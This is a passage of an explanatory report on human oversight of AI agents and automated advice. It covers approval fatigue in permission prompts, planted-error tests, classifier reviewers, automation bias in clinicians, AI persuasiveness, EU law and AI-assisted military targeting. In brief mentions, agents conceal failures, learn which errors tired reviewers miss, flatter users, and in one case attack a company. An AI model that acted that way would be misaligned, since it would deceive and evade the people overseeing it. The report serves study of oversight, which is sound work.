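### Approving plans and approving actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested checks on plans and checks on actions in one experiment. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulation. The 248 participants, recruited online, worked on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's original plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

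There were four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan. Another saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. A third group could do both, and the fourth accepted whatever the agent did.

| Average over the tasks | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
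| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Well-placed trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Well-placed trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

Trust counts as well placed if someone trusts good work or distrusts flawed work. The last row excludes cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. Editing lowered the average quality of the plans by a small but statistically significant amount. None of the other averages differed significantly, so checking made little difference overall.

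The averages combine help on some tasks with harm on others. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants checked the actions, 22 or 23 per cent of the trips came out right, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they didn't. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the itinerary ended up with a wrong result.

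Checking the plan helped with the currency task, where the agent had put two exchanges into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless someone split the step. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, and 10 to 13 per cent did with editing.

In the alarm task, the agent's plan was already perfect. Editing lowered its average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the share of correct results fell from about 92 per cent to under 80. Plan quality also fell on the other two tasks that began with a sound plan. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Perhaps people who are given an editable plan feel they ought to improve it.

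The most worrying result of the experiment is that people in the group with no involvement trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones. The published averages work out at 86 per cent trusting the flawed plans and 87 per cent trusting the sound ones. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans looked right because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required.

Checking was also tiring. The researchers measured cognitive load with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while involvement in execution affected effort and how well people felt they had done. People involved in both reported a higher load and took long enough that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected 30. Being involved in a stage made people less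 confident in it, but no better at judging it.

Even with a top-rated plan, the agent gave a wrong result in 235 of 717 runs, mostly because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. These errors belong to the last part of the goal-plan-execution gap, and a person who approved only the plan would have missed them. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brought steadier benefits than involving them in planning, though the clear evidence for a benefit comes from one task, the trip to Japan.

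The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of agents in 2026. With a better agent, people would have fewer flawed plans to repair but could still damage sound ones, so it would matter more when they were involved. He and colleagues suggest that the agent could first simulate the task, so that the user sees the plan and its outcome together. The purchasing manager would then review 20 draft orders before any went out.

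### What users do with the prompts

AI agents already produce a large volume of work in real use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions, and sometimes over 100, along with 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it, according to an AI model's classification. Someone who reviews the actions is therefore mostly reviewing the agent's choices. Groups of agents produce far more. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, many of which attacked the AI company Hugging Face, exchanged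 over 70,000 messages and files.

Many agents pause before an action and show the user a permission prompt. People can see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Users may read the plans more carefully, but the figures don't establish this. A purchasing manager whose agent is right 99 per cent of the time would approve 99 per cent of its actions even if she checked each one carefully. And a user may reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea.

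A better test of checking is to plant an error and see whether people catch it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

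If the purchasing manager caught 17 per cent of errors in her first 50 approvals and 5 per cent in the last ten, her ten minutes of work would lower the chance of an uncaught error from 45 to 40 per cent. She would spend nearly two hours approving actions for every error she caught.

The testers had less at stake than she does, because they worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check. But many of its customers had already turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

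*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as "already showing strain", but adds that oversight changes form with experience rather than simply disappearing. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic report, says interruptions rise from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. It also cautions that Claude Code requires approval of every action by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems, which takes less time but requires knowing how to recognise them.

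The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the reasoning that the agent displayed because there was too much of it. Time pressure is a poor reason to check less, since it doesn't make an error less harmful.

### Rules and automatic reviewers

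An agent can prompt people less often if they decide in advance what it may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, and a second had an AI model review the actions. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

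The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged each action. The time they saved on prompts did not reliably exceed the time they spent setting up the rules. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 did so because the person approved them when prompted.

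Going by the counts in Yan's study, people who judged every action blocked roughly 60 per cent of the overreach, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but some of the differences probably help explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, nearly all harmless. If this explanation is right, approving each action becomes less reliable as the agent improves. People in earlier automation experiments likewise checked a nearly perfect aid less than a poor one.

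Automatic review avoids fatigue. Anthropic's version uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so a person and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6 per cent. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar reviewer and says that it interrupts the user at least once in about 7 per cent of the chats that use it.

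Yan found no such advantage for the machine. People who judged each action blocked about 6 percentage points more overreach than the automatic reviewer did, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The results may differ because the kinds of error differed. A classifier can recognise that deleting a database is dangerous without knowing anything about the user, but it is harder to tell from outside whether someone wanted an agent to share a document. The purchasing manager could therefore let a classifier stop the agent from deleting the hospital's accounts, but she should check for herself that each ward is getting the right gloves.

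### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi see a more basic problem than tedious prompts. They argue that people have to oversee agents while they run, because a finished output can contain hidden errors and developers can't test every sequence of actions beforehand. They say this oversight takes attention, situation awareness and knowledge of the work, all of which people gradually lose when they hand work to machines.

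To support parts of this, the paper cites measurements from an observational study of endoscopists at several centres, which raised concern that they lose skill after working with AI, and from an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. It also cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. None of these studies measured whether people who supervise agents for months get worse at catching the agents' errors. The endoscopists and essay writers were using AI in their own work, and less connectivity is not the same as less ability. It is still reasonable to infer that supervising agents weakens people's ability to catch errors, since supervisors also do less of the work themselves.

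Anthropic's testers got worse at catching errors within a single session, which looks like fatigue or habit that a break might cure, rather than a lost skill. Some evidence also suggests that supervision can help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate ordinary websites and the manipulative designs, such as hidden terms, that these sites sometimes use. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. Supervising took attention, because they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on a split screen.

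The most speculative part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers train many models on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident, simplified summaries, which would lead users to check even less carefully. Agents might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They have evidence for some of its parts, including experiments in which agents concealed failures and others in which users preferred models that flattered them, but not of the whole loop occurring.

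Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more caught errors.

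Better explanations and logs may only partly solve the problem. People seldom study explanations closely, as with the practitioners who skipped the agent's reasoning, and a wrong explanation can make someone more likely to accept a wrong action.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the last view, that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't replace it if tired people supply the preferences. Their argument is persuasive for present systems, but it doesn't settle how much human checking would be worthwhile if errors became extremely rare.

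Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction at important moments.** The purchasing manager writes down her own choice of supplier before she sees the software's, or has to say what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer and better decisions.** The agent works alone within fixed limits and presents the 20 finished orders together, after software has checked whatever needs no judgement.
- **Measuring the checking.** The hospital looks at whether she spends less time on each review or stops asking questions, and plants known errors to see if she catches them.
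- **Training.** She learns which errors to expect and how to notice that her attention is slipping, and regularly does the work without AI.
- **Breaks and rotation.** Nobody approves actions for hours at a stretch.
- **Better roles.** The person who checks has the right expertise, doesn't gain from approving, and has no target that rewards speed.

Planted errors are especially useful with a reliable agent. The manager's agent makes an average of 0.6 real errors per run, and nobody knows about the ones she misses, so the hospital can't tell from her record how well she catches them. Planting one error per run would give the hospital a fair idea after 20 runs. It might also keep her alert, since she would know there was something to find. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use such measurements to monitor staff or judge their performance, and that people may learn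 to score well without checking any better.

These remedies also use up some of the time the agent saves. Suppose the manager keeps up her skill by making one switch in ten by hand, at two minutes per action. That switch takes her two hours, which averages 12 minutes across the ten switches. Approving every action would take her only ten minutes per switch.

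## Who decides when a machine recommends

A doctor with the power to reject the software's advice keeps formal authority over the treatment, but how much she affects it depends on how she uses that power.

### A score for the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University proposed a way to measure a person's causal influence on an outcome that a machine also affects. Their score is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part in it is known. If a machine's recommendation always determines which treatment a doctor gives, no uncertainty remains and the doctor scores 0. If the treatment has no connection with the recommendation, she scores 1.

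Uncertainty here means entropy, a quantity from information theory. To calculate it, multiply the probability p of each possible outcome by −log₂ p and add up the results. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If H stands for entropy, Z for the outcome and Y for the machine's part, the score is:

H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

The first term equals H(Y, Z) − H(Y), the joint uncertainty about the recommendation and the outcome minus the uncertainty about the recommendation alone. A hospital could estimate both from its records.

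Suppose the software recommends antibiotics for half the patients and surgery for the rest, and the doctor is equally likely to depart from either recommendation. The two treatments are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. If she departs from the advice 10 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, and she scores about 0.47. At 1 per cent, she scores about 0.08. The score at 10 per cent is as high as 0.47 because nobody could tell from the recommendations alone which patients she would treat differently.

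Random errors raise the score as much as good judgment does because they are just as unpredictable. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A careful doctor overrules exactly those 100 and gets every case right. A careless doctor means to follow all the advice but clicks the wrong button in 100 random cases. She corrects about 10 of the software's mistakes, spoils about 90 good recommendations and ends up with about 180 wrong treatments. Both doctors score 0.47. A third doctor studies every file but scores 0 because the software was right each time and she had nothing to overrule.

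A high score can also accompany worse decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was faulty from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green square showed a machine's verdict. For half the students, the lengths of good and faulty items overlapped so much that the items were hard to tell apart. Each student worked with an accurate machine, right 87 per cent of the time, and a poor one, right 69 per cent of the time.

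| Student's own ability | Machine | Score with the best use of the advice | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Low | Accurate | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| High | Poor | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| High | Accurate | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Students with low ability and an accurate machine had almost four times as much influence as they should have had. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the machine, but an employer who wanted people to contribute more, and measured contribution by the score, would have rated them highly.

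The score can help an organisation notice that its staff no longer affect the outcome. To decide whether they should have more influence, the organisation also needs to know how often they are right when they disagree with the machine.

### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly.

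Part of this gap may exist because right suggestions improved the ratings, not only because wrong ones made them worse. But wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The suggestions shown to the radiologists were also simulated, with an error rate the researchers chose, so the radiologists' results don't predict how many mistakes a real product would cause.

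*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect on pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The threshold that mattered was 25 per cent. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across this threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so its advice left them with nine more wrong answers. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further off than without time pressure.

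The study reports automation bias in about 7 per cent of assessments (38 of 560). That figure understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. An expert can be misled out of a right answer only when the AI is wrong and the expert was initially right, and many of the 560 assessments did not meet both conditions.

Training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public who had done the same task. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. They also warn against the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. By their account,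 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice that found no sign of doctors copying a machine. The trial compared the notes of doctors whose consultations a chatbot had assisted with those of doctors who worked without it. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is reassuring, but copying would not show up in the notes if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have thought anyway.

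### Judging first and hiding the recommendation

The pathologists and cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice, while the radiologists rated each mammogram with the AI's help. This may explain some of the difference, although the tasks also differed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this more directly by comparing ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think, including one that asked for their decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations alone can worsen over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

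Judging first protects people much less when the machine can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for one answer, and after each conversation they could change their own answer.

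| | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no better at resisting the chatbot that was always wrong. The questions were hard, and students in an earlier test had answered only 47 per cent of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Doctors usually have more knowledge to help them recognise bad advice. But they often learn whether a diagnosis was right only weeks later, if at all, so they may also lack the feedback that helped people in the experiment.

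A machine can also present evidence without recommending anything. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), three experiments on nutrition choices with a simulated AI. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation, they chose better but learned nothing, whether the AI's advice came before or after they made their own choice. They chose better and also learned when they saw only the explanation and had to reach a conclusion themselves. This fits the earlier icing experiment, in which wrong information harmed pilots less than wrong instructions did.

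On the ward, the software could show the doctor the patient's falling blood pressure and laboratory results, along with how strongly each points to infection or bleeding, and leave the diagnosis to her. She would have to think about the case, but the software would still have chosen which evidence she saw. If it left out the one blood test that pointed to bleeding, she might reason well and still make the wrong diagnosis.

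Judging before seeing the machine's advice leaves a useful record. A hospital could count how often the advice improved or worsened doctors' judgments by comparing their first and final answers with the patients' actual conditions.

### Advice that persuades

A chatbot trying to change someone's mind can be more persuasive than very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The most persuasive human group before any coaching was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with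 a chat about something else, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

Each participant could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

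In these experiments, the developers' models had instructions to persuade, which hospital software normally would not have. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The fading is less reassuring when someone acts on the advice at once, because a doctor who changes her mind months later can't undo the operation. The results suggest keeping advice short enough for the reader to examine each claim.

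### The feeling of being in control

People may notice when a machine takes over part of a decision. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) put 13 people with no particular flying expertise in a flight simulator. The machine always detected conflicts with other aircraft, but the researchers varied whether the participant or the machine chose a new heading, set it on the controls and pressed the button to engage it.

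| The machine's part after detecting the conflict | The person's part |
|---|---|
| None | Chooses, sets and engages the heading |
| Chooses the heading | Sets and engages it |
| Chooses and sets the heading | Engages it |
| Chooses, sets and engages the heading | Watches |

Participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The average rating fell at each step down the table. The second row is a small-scale case of a machine directing and a person carrying out. People felt less in control there than in the first row, although they made exactly the same hand movements. No row had a person choose the heading and a machine carry it out, so the experiment can't show whether people mind losing the choice more than losing the action.

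Berberian and colleagues also used an indirect measure, based on people's tendency to experience their own actions and the effects as closer together in time than they really are. The more the machine did, the longer the participants judged the delay between engaging the heading and seeing the result. But *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests that controlling the timing of an event may be enough to produce this shortening of perceived time, and leaves open its connection with the feeling of agency. The ratings are easier to interpret, though they come from only 13 people.

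A weaker feeling of control does no harm if it is accurate. It may even be useful, since a doctor who realises she is only signing orders can ask for more time. The greater danger is that people feel in control when they are not, and they do seem less guarded when a machine advises than when it acts. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for hypothetical tasks. They rejected all three 12 per cent of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38 per cent of the time when it would act for them.

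### When the law treats advice as a decision

European law has had to address when a machine's advice counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the article is read literally, a bank could avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse" whenever a computer produced a low credit score.

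The European Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

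The ruling puts real authority ahead of formal authority, and it also helps people get an explanation. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could have questioned the lender, which didn't have the calculation, while SCHUFA, which did, would have owed her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. But the court set no numerical threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score. A bank that followed the score 99 per cent of the time would be an easy case, and one that followed it 80 per cent of the time after reading each file would be much harder.

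The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and scoring people for credit, but exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify by doing only a preparatory task, and the Act gives indexing, searching and translating files as examples. But a system can't qualify if it profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to assess things like their reliability or performance at work, even if its task is preparatory. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore not exempt, though software that translates their applications may be.

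Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is a stronger safeguard than awareness, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still not know which piece of advice is wrong.

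None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American weapons policy focuses on the action stage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its strictest procedure, a review by senior officials before development and again before use, applies to certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If software suggests a target and an officer then launches a missile at it, the officer has selected the target. The laws of war and the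 Pentagon's general principles for AI still apply, but the directive contains much less about the software that made the suggestion.

### Whether to require human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that many rules requiring human oversight do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could depart from the machine's advice, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that they all rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly.

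He also criticizes the rules for giving false reassurance. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. It can then keep using the algorithm, while the official takes the blame for the algorithm's mistakes. Green would instead require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

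This criticism is strongest when officials know only what the algorithm tells them about a case. They can do much better with other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child protection service in Allegheny County after a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the report of maltreatment and the family's records. Douer and Meyer's model also implies that people have much influence only when they add something the machine lacks.

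Requiring a person's involvement also has benefits besides catching errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to an official who can change the outcome. An official can also notice that a rule is unjust even when the algorithm has applied it correctly. Simply abolishing the requirement would remove these protections without making any algorithm more accurate.

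Under Green's proposal, an agency could still keep its officials and test them with planted errors. If they caught hardly any, the agency would have to change the oversight or stop using the algorithm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so test results from one office may not hold in another.

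### Approving a strike

The same problem is more serious in war. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people, using software called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the software reportedly got information to senior commanders within minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. People still made the decisions, but far fewer people had handled the information beforehand.

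In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that human approval would mean little if AI agents built on language models carried out data fusion, the work of combining drone video, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture. Suppose a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent decides what to look for, which sensors to use, which of the conflicting reports to believe and when it has enough evidence to answer. It may notice that three cameras picked up a patch of blue like the hostage's clothes. The commander sees the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasons.

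According to Davidovic, initiative and interpretation are the two most important powers that move to the machine. The agent decides what to do next without asking, and it decides what its orders and the evidence mean. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and uses its memory of past events to change its plan. The latest draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic takes this to require, at a minimum, that human judgment be a real part of the explanation of why a target was hit. Data fusion often explains why an army struck one target and not another, so she concludes that a person's approval at the end doesn't meet the requirement if an agent fuses the data.

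Douer and Meyer's score can illustrate her point. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 vehicles and lists 20 as targets, and a commander rejects two of the 20. If the calculation covers all 1,000 vehicles, the commander scores about 0.07. If it covers only the 20 on the list, she scores 1, as if she alone had decided, because the machine gave all 20 the same verdict, which can't explain why the army attacked some and spared others. Someone who looks only at the moment of approval would therefore think the commander was in full control.

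One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people already exercised their judgment when they designed and tested the agent. She accepts that human judgment needn't be present at every step, but thinks an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans moves the outcome too far from anything its developers or commanders intended.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She thinks this would count if it were possible, but the agent processes too much information too quickly for people to follow. In practice, another AI system would have to monitor the agent, and people would supervise that system. She leaves open whether this would be enough, but points out that the people would be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether an attack was justified.

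She uses a comparison to answer the objection that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

The comparison shows that a person can make the final decision and still have little control over it, but not that this must happen. A prosecutor can ask whether the suspect has an alibi, and a commander with enough time and access to the original data can ask what the agent discarded. Commanders have also always relied on staff to filter information. The argument therefore depends on showing that an agent's filtering differs from a staff officer's in a relevant way. Davidovic offers some support for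 this, since an agent's interpretations are harder to inspect and it is harder to hold anyone responsible for them. A human analyst also exercises human judgment, even if the commander does not.

How far armies have gone in this direction is also uncertain. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, a data-fusion system from the defence company Anduril, runs on an agent of this kind. She expects armies to use such agents because of what the agents can do and because of official plans, including the promise of AI agents for battle management in an American strategy of January 2026. Some reports about existing systems are also disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. In their view, the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to require for an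 identification. If so, people made one of the most important choices in advance, by setting that threshold.

Davidovic thinks banning these agents is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, and to require tougher testing and fixed limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Where governments still rely on human judgment, she wants them to limit how far that judgment may be from the outcome.
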